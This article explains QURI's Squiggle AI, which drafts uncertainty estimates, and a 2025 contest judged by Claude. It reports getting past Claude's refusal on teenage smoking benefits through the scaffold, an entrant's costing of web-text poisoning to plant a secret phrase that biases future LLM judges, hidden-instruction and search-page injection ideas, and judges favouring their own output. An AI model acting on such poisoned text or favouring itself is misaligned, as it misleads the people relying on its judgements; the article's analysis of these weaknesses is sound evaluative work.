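# Squiggle AI and RoastMyPost: QURI's use of language models to draft estimates and check arguments

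## What QURI was and what it wanted from language models

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small US nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019 to build software for epistemics, the practice of forming accurate beliefs and the tools and habits that support it. It worked mainly for researchers in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, often with numbers, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. In January 2025 QURI announced Squiggle AI, which drafts estimates as short programs, and in December it announced RoastMyPost, which checks blog posts for errors. Both tools run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to write and analyse text and code. QURI stopped developing new software in June 2026, though it planned to keep both tools running.

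### Guesses with ranges

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a quantitative question, made by multiplying or adding a few guesses. The standard example is estimating how many piano tuners work in a city by guessing the number of pianos and how many one tuner looks after, then dividing. A cost-effectiveness model applies the same method to a decision by estimating how much good, or profit, an action yields per unit of money.

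Single guesses hide how unsure the guesser is. Gooen's first tool for showing that uncertainty was Guesstimate, a spreadsheet he made in 2016. Its cells can hold probability distributions, which are spreads of possible values with a likelihood for each. The Boston piano model in Guesstimate's *Introduction* starts from 100,000 pianos, then replaces that figure with a range of 85,000 to 150,000. The software draws thousands of random values from each range, does the arithmetic on every draw and plots the results.

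Squiggle, a programming language that QURI opened to outside users in 2022, calculates estimates from ranges. Its launch example estimates the number of piano tuners in New York, assuming that the city has 8.1 to 8.4 million people, that 0.2 to 1 percent of them have a piano, and that there are 2,000 to 50,000 pianos per tuner. The author is 90 percent confident that each true value lies within its range. These inputs give a median of about 3.7 tuners and a 90 percent range of roughly 0.6 to 22. Combining the ends of the ranges that give the fewest tuners, and then those that give the most, would produce a range of 0.3 to 42. That is too wide, because three separate guesses seldom all miss in the same direction. The average is about 6.7, almost twice the median, because the distribution has a long tail of high values. Ranking charities by expected value requires this kind of average, which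 a calculation with one typical number per input will miss.

Four tuners is surely too few for New York. The arithmetic is correct, but the last input is a bad estimate. QURI noted in the code that it had kept that range artificially narrow for the sake of the charts. Software of this kind carries uncertainty through a calculation accurately, but it can't correct a poor guess.

QURI began as a home for Gooen's projects and for Parallel Forecast, a venture by Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros. According to a timeline from QURI, Gooen left the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, in 2020 to work on QURI full-time. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* entry lists more than $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, received by June 2022. The team stayed very small. Nuño Sempere did research for a few years, and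 Slava Matyuhin then worked on Squiggle as a software engineer.

Matyuhin and Gooen also built Squiggle Hub, a website where people write, store and share Squiggle models. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes it as a middle path between spreadsheets, which most people can use, and programming environments, which scale to large projects. The announcement gives three imaginary users as examples. One writes down her estimates of the value of AI alignment, AI policy and biosafety work over ten years. Another imports her estimates into a model of where to donate, and his results change whenever she revises them. A third has machine-learning agents predict Squiggle functions in bulk. QURI had also gathered the language's documentation in one place so that users could give it to Claude, Anthropic's LLM, and get some help with the code.

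That help mattered because, in QURI's experience, even highly skilled experts often struggled with the basic programming and made errors in their models. QURI gave no error rate, but this is plausible, since someone can know a lot about malaria without knowing how to write functions that return distributions. Fermi estimates follow simple patterns and reuse common assumptions, so they seemed well suited to an LLM.

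### The 2024 case for machine-run analysis

In June 2024, half a year before Squiggle AI came out, Gooen described a much larger ambition in a long essay on LLMs, forecasting and epistemics, which he called a rough brainstorm. Its central idea is the LLM-based epistemic process. An epistemic process is any set of procedures for analysing something uncertain, whether carried out by one journalist or by a large system of people and programs. It is LLM-based when LLMs do most or all of the work, though Gooen expected them to start with perhaps a tenth of it and gradually take on more.

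Gooen split the work into thirteen parts. For a foundation deciding whether to fund a vaccination programme, data collection gathers the available figures. A world model stores assumptions about people and organisations, as text, probabilities or code, so that they can be reused for later questions (Gooen had Squiggle Hub in mind for this). Human elicitation fills the gaps, and might involve the system identifying a specialist whose opinion is worth having, emailing them and offering a fee. Numeric modelling turns the material into an estimate, preferably by combining the results of several quite different methods. Forecasting assigns probabilities to what will happen. Presentation determines what the foundation sees, and Gooen wanted tests of how often readers misunderstand it. He also imagined trusted systems that act without presenting a report, for example by ordering someone vitamin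 D supplements instead of showing them the research.

For most parts he proposed a test task, such as estimating some variable as well as possible within a fixed number of LLM calls, so that developers could study each part separately. He also thought LLMs were easier to study than people, because researchers can freeze a version, run it 500 times in parallel, change one thing and run it again. They can also test it on past events by limiting the data it sees, whereas nobody can limit what a human forecaster remembers. But he recognized that an LLM may already have been trained on the answers, so a fair test needs questions about events after its release.

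Gooen knew that LLMs were weak at forecasting. They were often poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence didn't match how often they were right. He attributed this partly to developers tuning them to please users.

All this would need a lot of scaffolding, the ordinary software around an LLM that gives it instructions, runs its output and sends errors back. Gooen used the term to include databases, web applications and pipelines for large batches of jobs as well. He acknowledged that scaffolds change often, cost a lot to deploy and differ between teams, which makes them hard to study. Users also tend to settle on one or two systems and ignore the rest. He thought prize money would not help much, since he did not expect people to build excellent scaffolds independently for less than $50,000.

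The benefits he listed range from modest to enormous. Cheap forecasts could be built into other software and help with insurance edge cases or project budgets. A standard LLM system could settle subjective questions on prediction markets by averaging about twenty runs. People with much better forecasts would make fewer foreseeable mistakes, and well-informed organisations might coordinate better and fight fewer wars.

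He thought the most likely failure was that nonprofit projects in this area would have no effect. He also worried about AI companies using better epistemics to build AI faster, authoritarian governments using them to control people, and firms forecasting their customers' behaviour better than the customers could. He was fairly relaxed about AI companies, because the bad outcome requires a company to become much wiser about building AI and hardly wiser about its dangers. He argued that developers could limit the harm by using their own tools to assess whether further work was worth doing, and stopping if the answer was no. This safeguard is weak, because a tool can be good at estimating a charity's impact and bad at estimating its own, and one developer's decision to stop does not bind another.

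In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (February 2025), Gooen was more confident than before about what LLMs could do, but expected less benefit from it. He defined an AI intellectual as software that does high-level strategic analysis about as well as respected human commentators. He thought existing technology was enough to build one, partly because the writers his community trusts most work from public information and careful thought. But he expected people to take little notice. Bad decisions often come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, which better analysis does not fix, and he guessed that a company with 20 percent better strategy might see only 0.5 percent more growth in profits. When a commenter worried that strategic ability might be the last thing AI needs before it can take over the world, Gooen replied that the view seemed "too clean". He expected strategy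 to improve bit by bit, with limited effects at each step, and suggested building slow, expensive systems with little power to act.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which Gooen posted in March 2025 and labelled speculative fiction, describes a darker possibility. In 2028, supporters of Donald Trump, the far left and the political centre each consult a reasoning system with their own worldview built in. The most accurate system is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and appeals mainly to hedge funds and a few academics. The partisan systems become skilled at keeping their users' trust, then compete for the undecided, until most people with money or influence have permanently settled on one system or another. The story assumes that humanity has broadly solved AI alignment, so the systems do what their users want. It provides no evidence, but it identifies a gap in the 2024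 case, which included much about producing accurate beliefs and little about why most people would choose them.

### Would good forecasts help, and would the scaffolds last?

A commenter on the 2024 essay accepted that LLMs could write and answer well-defined questions, but doubted that this would lead to good decisions in complicated settings. Someone still has to frame the options as conditional questions (if we do this, how likely is that?), judge the odds correctly and use the answers before the decision is made. The commenter told a story about a foreign government that had refused to sign an agreement with the United States for twenty years. A forecast gives the agreement a 10 percent chance in the coming year. Then a new ambassador has the idea of meeting every member of parliament individually, and the agreement goes through. The forecast may have been sensible, but the outcome changed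 because of a plan that no one had asked the forecaster to consider.

Gooen answered that forecasters can handle conditional questions by writing functions that take an action as input and return a probability, and that people are bad at this too. He granted that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for a while, but thought a lot of strategic work was more generic than the ambassador's. He did not address the point about getting forecasts into live decisions, though he partly conceded it in a later essay, where he observed that forecasts relevant to a decision are often ignored. Better models do not remove this part of the objection.

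The other objection, which Gooen himself raised as a crux, is that LLMs may later do the work that scaffolds do now. A scaffold can break a long task into a plan, but AI developers were already training models to plan. It can also ask an LLM for only the changes to a document, which saves rewriting the whole thing, but a developer could make such edits fast in the model itself. If most progress comes this way, a few large companies decide what the tools can do, and a small nonprofit's months of engineering lose their value. AI researchers call the general version of this argument the "bitter lesson". It holds that methods that exploit more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human know-how.

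There are decent replies. A scaffold is useful while it lasts, its builders learn things they can apply to the next model, and a working demonstration may persuade better-funded groups to invest. Test sets can stay useful after the systems they first measured have been replaced. When a user recommended Python tools over Squiggle, Gooen also pointed out that most of Squiggle AI's software would still work with a different language. That helps if QURI picked the wrong language, but not if a general model can write and run a good estimate unaided.

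### Maintenance mode

On 19 June 2026 Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would do no new research and build no new software. He was about to start an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, which he thought had higher expected value than continuing at QURI. He had felt constrained by the money available for running AI models, and was more worried that very powerful AI would arrive soon. He thought he was unlikely to return to QURI full-time.

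Gooen had been QURI's main staff member for the last year. After he left, QURI had no full-time employees and a couple of part-time contractors, though he remained president of the board. QURI planned to keep Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost running with security updates, and to formally close Foretold and Metaforecast, two older forecasting projects that had already stopped working. Committed funding covered servers, upkeep, legal costs and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen described Guesstimate and Squiggle as cheap to maintain, but did not say the same of RoastMyPost.

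A commenter on the announcement offered to take over QURI and estimated that this would need about $1 million over two years. Gooen replied that fundraising had been "definitely not trivial" even though QURI had mostly asked for much less, one year at a time. He said most funders in effective altruism now focused on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risks. Two had taken an interest in QURI's kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and later a forecasting fund at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, but both closed fairly quickly. He also thought there was little to take over, since QURI had a simple brand and a niche community but no staff and not much intellectual property.

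The same commenter asked why Guesstimate and Squiggle had never become a business. Gooen said that the market was small and that he cared more about helping altruistic researchers than about selling to companies. He was also unsure whether Squiggle now offered a large company enough, especially as LLMs had grown much more powerful, "changing the trade-offs around decision tools". This doubt applies to Squiggle the worry about scaffolds that he had raised in his 2024 essay, but he did not give it as a reason for winding QURI down.

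## How Squiggle AI drafts an estimate, and how well it did

Squiggle AI takes a question in ordinary English, such as whether a small nonprofit should pay for Slack, and writes a Squiggle program that answers it with ranges. Users don't need to know Squiggle. QURI first tried asking Claude and ChatGPT directly but found the results inadequate, so it spent a few months building a scaffold. *Introducing Squiggle AI* (Gooen, 2025) presents the result as both a practical tool and an experiment in how well LLMs reason about uncertain questions.

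### From a question to a running program

A user of the AI page on Squiggle Hub picks one of two modes. "Create" starts from a written request, and "Improve" starts from existing Squiggle code that needs repairs or changes. In Create mode, the scaffold takes the LLM through up to four steps.

First the LLM writes a complete draft. It tries to follow QURI's style guide and adds some tests, lines that check whether a result is possible (for example, that a probability lies between 0 and 1). This step happens once. If the program fails to run, the LLM repairs the code until there are no more errors. The results are then checked, and the LLM changes the estimates if a test has failed or an output looks suspicious. Finally, it documents the program, mostly by explaining what each variable means, though it sometimes also adjusts a variable or reorganises the code.

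The user chooses how many times to run the last two steps, including zero. Either step can break working code, which then goes back for repair. In QURI's informal testing, extra rounds of checking and documenting improved the results up to a point. Gooen still advised people to start with no extra rounds, generate a few cheap drafts, and use Improve on their favourites.

The repair loop is the only one of these steps with a clear test, which is whether the program runs. The check on the estimates is much weaker because the same LLM that guessed the numbers also reviews them. It may well notice a negative cost, but it is less likely to notice that a sensible-looking range is wrong.

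Most of the engineering went into getting LLMs to write valid code. Squiggle is a young language, so LLMs were trained on few examples of it and don't write it correctly without help. The scaffold therefore supplies about 20,000 tokens (the fragments of text that an LLM reads) of information about Squiggle, or very roughly 15,000 English words. To reduce the cost, QURI used prompt caching, in which the LLM's provider stores text that many requests share and charges less for reusing it. QURI also compiled a long list of mistakes that LLMs make in Squiggle, with a solution for each. It put most of these in the prompts and used ordinary pattern-matching code to catch some of the others.

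QURI got better results by writing separate instructions for each of the four steps. A single prompt would have been simpler, but LLMs tended not to follow large parts of very long prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the LLM that Squiggle AI used at launch, often returned no more than about 200 lines at a time, so a complicated estimate could take several prompts.

At launch, a single LLM call cost 1 to 4 cents and a full run cost $0.10 to $0.35, which QURI paid unless users supplied their own Anthropic API key. Most runs took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes and produced 100 to 200 lines of code. Runs frequently stalled because QURI had hit the provider's usage limits or its account was short of credit, and Gooen advised users to start another run when this happened.

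In early 2025 QURI moved the tool to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and reported, after limited experiments, that programs could now reach about 500 lines. Later that year it switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from xAI. Initial tests showed "meaningful improvements in code generation".

Longer programs can include more considerations, but they also contain more guesses to check. Gooen had already found it hard to make complex estimates understandable. People who write an estimate themselves know what is in it, but someone who receives 200 lines of code after a minute has to work out the assumptions, and may not be a programmer.

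### The Slack example, worked through

In one of QURI's published examples, a ten-person nonprofit is considering Slack Pro, a paid version of the workplace chat service. The main assumption is that a searchable chat history saves each user 1 to 4 hours a month. Squiggle AI estimated the return at about ten times the cost.

A few lines of Squiggle can produce a similar answer. The value of an hour ($40), the monthly price per user ($8.75) and all the results that follow from them are illustrations added here.

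```
hoursSaved = 1 to 4
valuePerHour = 40
pricePerUser = 8.75
returnOnCost = hoursSaved * valuePerHour / pricePerUser

mean(returnOnCost)
cdf(returnOnCost, 1)
```

The number of staff doesn't appear because it multiplies the cost and the benefit equally. Squiggle treats `1 to 4` as a 90 percent range and fits a lognormal distribution to it, a curve with a long tail of high values. The mean is about 2.2 hours, worth $87, which is ten times the price. The last line calculates the chance that the return is below 1, meaning that the subscription costs more than it saves. This would happen if a user saved less than about 13 minutes a month, which has a chance of less than one in ten million given this range.

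Nobody should be that sure about office software. It is easy to imagine a team whose members hardly ever look up an old message. Lowering the bottom of the range from an hour to six minutes, and leaving everything else alone, gives a very different picture:

| Hours saved per user per month | Mean return | Median return | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10.0 times the cost | 9.1 times | almost nil |
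| 0.1 to 4 | 5.4 times the cost | 2.9 times | about 17 percent |

Buying Slack is still better on average, and with about $90 a month at stake, the nonprofit can try it and cancel. But the typical outcome is now less than a third as good, with about a one in six chance of losing money. That difference would matter a great deal if the decision were about a large grant that the funder couldn't take back.

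Nothing in the first version reveals the problem. The code runs, the arithmetic is right, and a test that the hours are positive would pass. The estimate is nearly certain only because of one narrow guess in the first line, and QURI found that LLMs make such guesses too often.

### Nets, cigarettes and bottle caps

Another published example compares the cost-effectiveness, as charity, of restoring Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Squiggle AI estimated that $1 billion would buy 8 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) through the foundation and 9,000 through the cathedral. A QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health. The core calculation took 12 lines.

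These figures work out to $125 per QALY for nets and about $111,000 for the cathedral, a ratio of nearly 900. Even if both figures were wrong by a factor of ten in the cathedral's favor, nets would still be nearly nine times as cost-effective. Rough estimates are good for questions like this, but they can't settle whether QALYs are the right unit for a cathedral. The program compared health effects with the benefits of tourism, and someone who values Notre-Dame for its history or religious meaning would reject that comparison regardless of the numbers.

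The estimate of taboo activities for teenagers is much less convincing. Squiggle AI calculated that smoking cigarettes would bring a teenager $500 to $2,000 a year in social capital, roughly the value of being better liked or connected. Gooen called this "clearly overconfident". He published it because Claude would usually refuse a direct question about the benefits of teenage smoking, but the scaffold got it to produce a number. He had noticed the same thing with less provocative questions. Claude was sometimes very reluctant to pick the best of several decisions, but it would estimate the impact of each and rank them right away when he asked.

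That willingness is useful to an analyst who wants an uncomfortable option estimated along with the rest, but it doesn't make the number any better. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is wrong. A range in dollars looks as credible here as it does in the Slack example, even though it is hard to think what evidence this one could be based on.

Gooen did not edit these examples, but he typically chose each from two or three runs, so they are probably somewhat better than a user's first attempt. He also offered to run readers' questions, and one of these is closer to ordinary use. On LessWrong, a forum with many readers interested in rationality and AI, a commenter on *Introducing Squiggle AI* asked about the EU rule that plastic bottle caps must stay attached to their bottles. Gooen ran the question as written, then again with background information from Perplexity, an AI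 search service.

He posted two estimates that used the extra information. Both put the cost of the rule at roughly €5.1 billion and the benefit at around 30 to 3,000 QALYs. They valued a QALY at about €50,000 to €150,000, so even the highest benefit at the highest value per QALY is worth €450 million, less than a tenth of the cost. Gooen thought this was reasonable as a first pass, but he doubted the QALY figure, which was a direct guess in both programs instead of being built up from smaller parts. He called the ranges "wildly overconfident" if they were supposed to cover sea life.

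The commenter had given protecting sea life as one purpose of the rule, so this doubt affects the whole result. The agreement between the two runs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both started from the same pasted information. Still, the output helped Gooen find the weak point quickly. He suggested modeling that parameter further, which is a sensible way to use a rough draft.

### How much it helped

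Gooen, the tool's main user, reported that his time to make a model had fallen from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. About 20 people attended QURI's three Squiggle workshops, and participants strongly preferred Squiggle AI to writing the code by hand. In the months before the launch post, 30 people outside the team ran 168 workflows.

The time saving of at least fourfold is believable, but it was reported by the tool's designer, who knew Squiggle better than nearly anyone. He could read a generated program quickly and spot a silly assumption, which a newcomer may not manage. The workshop result is also believable, though the comparison was an easy one for Squiggle AI, since most people would rather type a question than learn a programming language. It doesn't show whether participants would have preferred Squiggle AI to a spreadsheet or plain ChatGPT. The 168 workflows average between five and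 six per person. QURI recommended two to four runs for each question, so many users may have tried only a couple of questions.

None of these figures measures accuracy. Gooen said QURI had no quantitative measure of quality, partly because cost-effectiveness estimates rarely have a known correct answer to compare them with.

Gooen reported that the estimates were often highly overconfident, even though some prompts warned against this, and that they often left out important considerations. He also found that different runs of the same question often reached very different results. Squiggle AI couldn't search the web, so any figure the user didn't supply came from the LLM's training or a guess. When a LessWrong commenter asked for built-in search, Gooen said it was one of the top things under consideration.

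Gooen told users not to trust the default distributions or key assumptions, and to adjust the programs heavily to reflect their own views. Running a question several times helps by showing where the programs disagree, but if every run leaves out the same consideration, comparing them won't reveal the omission. A user who follows this advice avoids writing code but still has to do most of the thinking. Gooen often used the unedited output when he wanted a quick check on a hunch. That is reasonable for someone with his experience, but it is the habit most likely to mislead other users.

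Users' comments were mostly positive. One user was using the tool to improve cost-effectiveness estimates in research on zakat, the Islamic duty to give to charity. Another asked a question about a field he knew nothing about but his roommate knew well, and he thought the program's structure made it easy to draw out the roommate's expertise. This may be the best use anyone described. The LLM lists the quantities that matter, and a person who knows the subject replaces its guesses.

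Within days of the launch, a LessWrong user described trying to recreate in Squiggle AI some risk-modelling plots that Claude had made for him in an ordinary conversation. He eventually got most of what he wanted, but it was slower and more frustrating than asking Claude for interactive plots directly. He also expected Claude to get better at this within months, which matched the worry about general models overtaking scaffolds. Gooen replied that Squiggle AI was for fairly specific uses, mainly cost-effectiveness models without much complicated programming, and that Claude's own environment made more sense for custom charts. He could also imagine Claude calling on Squiggle AI when it needed an estimate.

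### Why not Python?

QURI could have had the LLM write Python, which LLMs know far better than Squiggle. Roman Leventov, a commenter on the launch post, recommended PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic models, and marimo, a notebook program that updates results when people change an input. He thought the two together could be just as interactive as Squiggle, and marimo already had free hosting, sharing and an AI assistant. He accepted that PyMC might be somewhat more cumbersome for just combining a few ranges, but he doubted that this justified maintaining a separate language and web server, particularly since PyMC can also handle more ambitious models.

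A good library can also reduce the extra awkwardness. *Announcing Squigglepy, a Python package for Squiggle* introduced a library that copies many of Squiggle's functions so that people can use them alongside Python's usual statistics and charting tools.

Gooen answered that it is easy to be let down by promising new projects. People had urged QURI to commit to the programming languages Julia and OCaml, and the lead developers of one appealing OCaml library had since left. Marimo seemed to him to be the work of two people. Leventov pointed out that it had raised $5 million, but Gooen was just as hesitant to rely on software that depends on venture capital. His concern is a fair reason to be careful with marimo, but it hardly applies to Python itself, which is in no danger of disappearing.

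Gooen also replied that QURI could switch Squiggle AI to Python without too much difficulty. This is surely true of the four-step workflow, since drafting, repairing, checking and documenting would work in any language. But QURI had also put a lot of effort into the Squiggle documentation and the catalogue of Squiggle mistakes, which were necessary only because LLMs didn't know the language. Most of that work would be useless in Python. Leventov's objection is therefore stronger than Gooen's reply suggests, because with Python a team this small could have spent more of its time on the quality of the estimates and less on getting the code to run.

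The best argument for Squiggle is that people can read it. *What is estimational programming?* proposes that an estimate should be auditable, meaning that others can reproduce and interpret it, and describes Squiggle as unusual in having estimation as its main purpose. Readability matters more when an LLM has written the program, because none of the readers wrote the code. A charity director who has never programmed can read `hoursSaved = 1 to 4` and object to it. Another commenter thought Squiggle's natural audience was people who are comfortable with probability but not with complex code, and suggested keeping the language while letting the LLM use Python behind the scenes. That would have kept the estimates readable, but QURI would still have had to maintain the language.

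### Whether it still works

It is unclear whether Squiggle AI still works in late 2026. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen included Squiggle Hub among the projects to be kept running and said QURI would review outside contributions when it could, but didn't mention Squiggle AI by name. Squiggle itself needs little more than a server, but the AI feature also depends on other companies' LLMs, so someone has to pay to use them and replace them when their makers retire them. Gooen's outline of the maintenance budget doesn't mention LLM fees. The code is open source, so others could run their own copy if the hosted version stopped.

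## The 2025 contest in which a language model judged estimates

Before releasing Squiggle AI, QURI discussed how to measure the quality of an estimate in an October 2024 essay, *Enhancing Mathematical Modeling with LLMs*. It compares the problem to grading written essays, which can be informative, enjoyable or original, with no single scale for all three. It lists four features an estimate can have. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and dimensionality is the ability to answer many related questions at once, such as what any company will be worth on any date. Interpretability lets readers follow the estimate, and customizability lets them put in their own assumptions. These features lead to several benefits, including auditability.

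An estimate can have one of these features without the others. In the essay's example, one person guesses that New York has 5 to 20 piano tuners because that range sounds right, while another sets out a calculation step by step. The calculation is easier to examine, but the guess may be closer to the truth.

Accuracy is the easiest to score, because a developer can compare an estimate with a known correct answer. QURI recommended doing this wherever clear answers exist. It thought auditability would be hard to evaluate, though LLMs could at least grade it, and that improving customizability would depend on user feedback. ChatGPT and Claude often gave good estimates in plain prose, so QURI also wanted formal models, which take longer to write and run, to offer something more.

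QURI was unsure whether accuracy on questions with clear answers would carry over to questions without them. This doubt is serious because cost-effectiveness questions rarely have clear answers. The essay suggests a partial solution, which is to check how much a model reduces uncertainty. If a hunch has a standard deviation of 30 and a model brings that down to 15, the model has probably improved on the hunch. But this works only if the model's ranges are calibrated, and Squiggle AI's were often too narrow.

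### A $300 prize and a published rubric

In February 2025 QURI tried using an LLM to judge a contest. QURI's *$300 Fermi Model Competition* (2025) offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate posted within two weeks, and encouraged entrants to let AI do most of the work. The LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored every entry from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and QURI averaged three runs for each entry. Surprise, or how far the findings departed from what rationalists and effective altruists would expect, counted for 40 percent of the total. Relevance to those communities, robustness and quality counted for 20 percent each.

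QURI published the judge's prompts in advance, so entrants could write for the judge instead of for human readers. This is called "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. To discourage it, QURI's staff could deduct up to the whole score, for example if an entry contained hidden instructions to the LLM. They deducted nothing, after what QURI described as a cursory glance.

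One reader on the EA Forum worried about the weight given to surprise, since an extreme number may be wrong. QURI (2025) replied that a model is not very useful if it returns the answer you started with, and that a surprising but poor entry would lose marks on the other criteria. That depends on the judge detecting that the entry is poor, and even then, one extra point for surprise makes up for two points lost on robustness.

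Seven people submitted eight entries. *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* (2025) gives these scores:

| Author | Total | Surprise | Relevance | Robustness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dmartin89 | 7.76 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| kairos_ | 7.60 | 7.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Shankar Sivarajan | 7.43 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Joey Marcellino | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Denkenberger | 6.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
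| Steven Byrnes | 6.5 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| niplav | 5.8 | 3.3 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Shankar Sivarajan (another entry) | 5.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

The winner estimated that climate migration could produce $148 billion worth of innovation over 30 years. kairos_ estimated that people in the West would save 12 million lives a year if they gave 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities. In their better-placed entry, Sivarajan estimated that working through an LLM's answer to a simple question by hand would be about as big a job as building a city of a million people.

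Another entrant estimated that it would cost between $1,000 and $100,000 to plant enough text on the internet to make a future LLM judge favor entries containing a secret phrase. That is too much to spend to win a $300 prize, but not to win grants awarded by an LLM judge. A commenter thought it could be cheaper to plant one page where an LLM would find it in a web search.

The judge had instructions to grade on a curve with a median of 5, but each prompt included only one entry, so the judge had no others for comparison. None of the eight entries scored below 5.3 for robustness or 6.2 for quality, perhaps because all of them were better than a typical Fermi estimate.

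### A narrow win and a corrected result

The top two totals work out as follows, with the criteria in the same order as in the table:

```
dmartin89: 0.4 × 7.67 + 0.2 × 7.50 + 0.2 × 7.17 + 0.2 × 8.80 ≈ 7.76
kairos_:   0.4 × 7.00 + 0.2 × 9.00 + 0.2 × 7.00 + 0.2 × 8.00 = 7.60
```

The winner's surprise score is the average of three runs, which gave 8, 8 and 7. A one-point change in one run moves the total by 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13. If one of the 8s had been a 7, dmartin89 would still have won, by 7.63 to 7.60. If both had been 7s, the total would have been 7.49 and kairos_ would have won.

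The choice of weights also affected the ranking. On the three other criteria alone, kairos_ averages 8.0 and dmartin89 7.8, and niplav's entry would have tied for third instead of coming seventh.

QURI first announced a different winner. A participant then examined the web application that QURI had coded quickly with AI and found an error in the calculations. When QURI redid them, dmartin89's surprise score came out much higher and the entry moved into first place. QURI's correction doesn't name the original winner, but it was presumably kairos_, who received a new $100 prize for second place to make up for the confusion. It helped that QURI had put the results online, because the mistake was in ordinary software and rerunning the judge would not have revealed it.

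### What the judge could check

The winning entry, by dmartin89 (2025), in *Climate Migration's Hidden Innovation Dividend*, is a short Squiggle program with long comments. It starts with 216 million climate migrants by 2055 and assumes that 15 percent of them move to innovation hubs. Of those, 12 percent are skilled, and every thousand skilled workers produce 1.8 patents a year. The program raises the result for diversity and the exchange of knowledge, then lowers it for strained infrastructure and slow integration. Using only the central values:

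```
216 million × 0.15 × 0.12 × 0.0018 × 1.48 × 1.25 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 30 years
  ≈ 297,000 patents
297,000 × $500,000 ≈ $149 billion
```

This agrees with the entry's headline figure. The entry also gives a value of $4,582 per migrant, which does not follow from the program. The code divides the total value by all climate migrants, and $148 billion divided by 216 million is about $685. The $4,582 probably came from dividing by the 32 million who reach the hubs, which gives almost exactly that number. All three surprise runs cited the $4,582 as significant or substantial, and none flagged it as nearly seven times too high.

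The reasoning has larger problems. The program multiplies one year's patents by 30, as though all 216 million people had moved at the start. If they arrived at a steady rate, about half would be there on average, and the total would fall to roughly $74 billion. One robustness run produced a comment that the treatment of time might be too simple, but the score was still 7. The entry also presents the idea that migrants could be worth more when concentrated in hubs as a counterintuitive insight. The program assumes this rather than testing it, because it counts patents only from people who reach a hub. The judge called the idea "especially counterintuitive" and counted it towards the surprise score.

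The judge had similar trouble with the runner-up. In that entry, kairos_ used a formula in which extra donations save fewer and fewer lives:

```
L = Lmax × (1 − exp(−D / Dscale))
```

Here D is the $4 trillion donated each year, Lmax is the most lives that charity could save, and Dscale sets how quickly the good opportunities run out. With Dscale at $100 billion, D is 40 times as large, so the exponential term is practically zero and the answer is Lmax. The estimate of 12 million lives is therefore the value kairos_ chose for Lmax from a range of 10 to 15 million. The choice of Dscale hardly affects the result, since making it ten times larger only lowers the answer from 12 million to 11.8 million. The output of one robustness run wrongly describes this choice as a critical assumption that significantly affects the result.

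Some of the judge's comments were useful, including a request for better support for the 15 percent going to innovation hubs and a question about where kairos_ had found the value of Lmax. A human reviewer might well have raised both points. But the prompts requested ratings and included no instruction to recompute anything, and the judge seems to have worked from the text without running the code. A newer LLM that could run the program and had instructions to verify every figure would probably catch the $4,582 error, but it would need outside evidence to check the 15 percent.

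In Denkenberger's entry, researchers at ALLFED, a nonprofit that plans for global catastrophes, used Squiggle AI to compare two ways of protecting essential workers in an extreme pandemic. Squiggle AI estimated that planning was 34 times as cost-effective as stockpiling protective equipment, with a range of 8.5 to 140. The researchers supplied no numbers, but they checked one of the program's inputs, the cost of a US stockpile, against an expert's figure. The expert's $20 billion was at the top of the program's range of $4 billion to $20 billion. This check was useful but covered only one input, and nobody could look up the ratio itself.

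### One judge, or many

The winner had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to gather data and validate assumptions, so the same LLM helped to write the entry and then graded it. This can distort scores, because LLM judges tend to favor their own output. Newer LLMs may not fix this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 LLMs and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could worsen it. This does not prove that the bias decided QURI's contest. The runner-up had also used a Claude model to find a question, though OpenAI's o3-mini did most of the reasoning, and eight entries are too few to separate the effect of the judge's preferences from the quality of the entries.

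QURI averaged three runs to guard against random variation in the judge's scores, but averaging doesn't correct the judge's bias. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the sum of true quality, the judge's lasting bias and random noise, and also allows for differences between questions and between repeated answers. Averaging three runs cuts the typical noise to about 58 percent of its size. The contest had little noise to remove, since kairos_ received the same score in all three runs on every criterion.

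Zhu and colleagues had five LLM judges score answers from three LLMs to 80 two-part questions. A judge that overscores every LLM by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, but they found that one judge's bias towards different LLMs could differ by about 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. The task differed from grading Fermi estimates, but that gap is about ten times the margin in QURI's contest. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small LLM, ranked itself first when the other judges together placed it last. Zhu and colleagues recommend giving each judge an equal share of the items so that their biases cancel. They define bias as a departure from the panel's average, so their method would not detect an error that all five judges share.

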